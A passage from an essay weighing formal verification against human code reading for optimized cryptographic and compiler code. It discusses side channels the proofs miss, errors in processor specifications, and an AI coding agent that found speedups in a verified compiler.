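The usual objection to replacing reading with checks is that a proof covers only what its specification states. Cryptographic code, for instance, shouldn't take longer for some secret keys than for others, because an attacker could time it to learn about the key. CryptOpt's theorem doesn't cover timing. Kuepper and colleagues argue informally that the original routines have no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets, and that CryptOpt's random changes never introduce any. The checker partly supports this argument because it rejects all jumps and accepts only memory addresses at fixed offsets.

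SLOTHY keeps the programmer's instructions, so it can't introduce an instruction whose running time depends on the data. Abdulrahman and colleagues see this as an advantage over superoptimizers that choose their own instructions. But the order of instructions can also leak information. On one NXP chip, when an exclusive OR is right next to a load or store, the chip's power use reveals how many 1s are in the results. SLOTHY could create such a pair by accident, and its graph comparison would still accept the program.

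They reply that a programmer who knows about the leak can add a constraint that keeps those instructions apart. They haven't studied this in detail, but it seems reasonable. Reading the fast code wouldn't be enough to find the leak, because nothing in the two instructions shows it. Someone had to measure the chip. Once the leak is known, a solver can enforce the constraint more reliably than a reviewer can.

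The reply works less well for requirements nobody has thought of, because a reader sometimes notices a problem without looking for it and a checker can't. Readers noticed such problems in the GPU kernels that had wrongly passed their tests.

The specification can also be wrong. Heule and colleagues found 58 errors in formulas that people had written carefully for this purpose, and such an error could lead a tool like STOKE's validator to approve a wrong program. But many proofs can share one model of the processor, so correcting a mistake in it improves all of them. CryptOpt's 18 routines on ten processors make 180 programs, and each new processor adds 18 more, so an expert's time is much better spent reviewing one set of instruction descriptions thoroughly than reading every program.

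Careful reading hasn't been very reliable in this field either. After bugs turned up in an implementation of a signature scheme, the cryptographer Thomas Pornin wrote that the traditional method of "being super careful" had failed. Kuepper and colleagues quoted him in a talk about CryptOpt.

Reading code can still help find improvements. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a compiler that its developer built and verified with an AI coding agent. Audits of the code "played a relatively minor role", but the developer twice asked the agent to find out why compilation was slow. Both times, the agent found inefficient lists in the compiler's code and replaced them with hash maps. The second change made the slowest compilations five times faster. The agent also read the assembly the compiler produced and suggested a better way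 to choose which values to move from registers to memory, which made some programs up to 1.85 times faster. The proofs couldn't have revealed these improvements, because slow code can still be correct.
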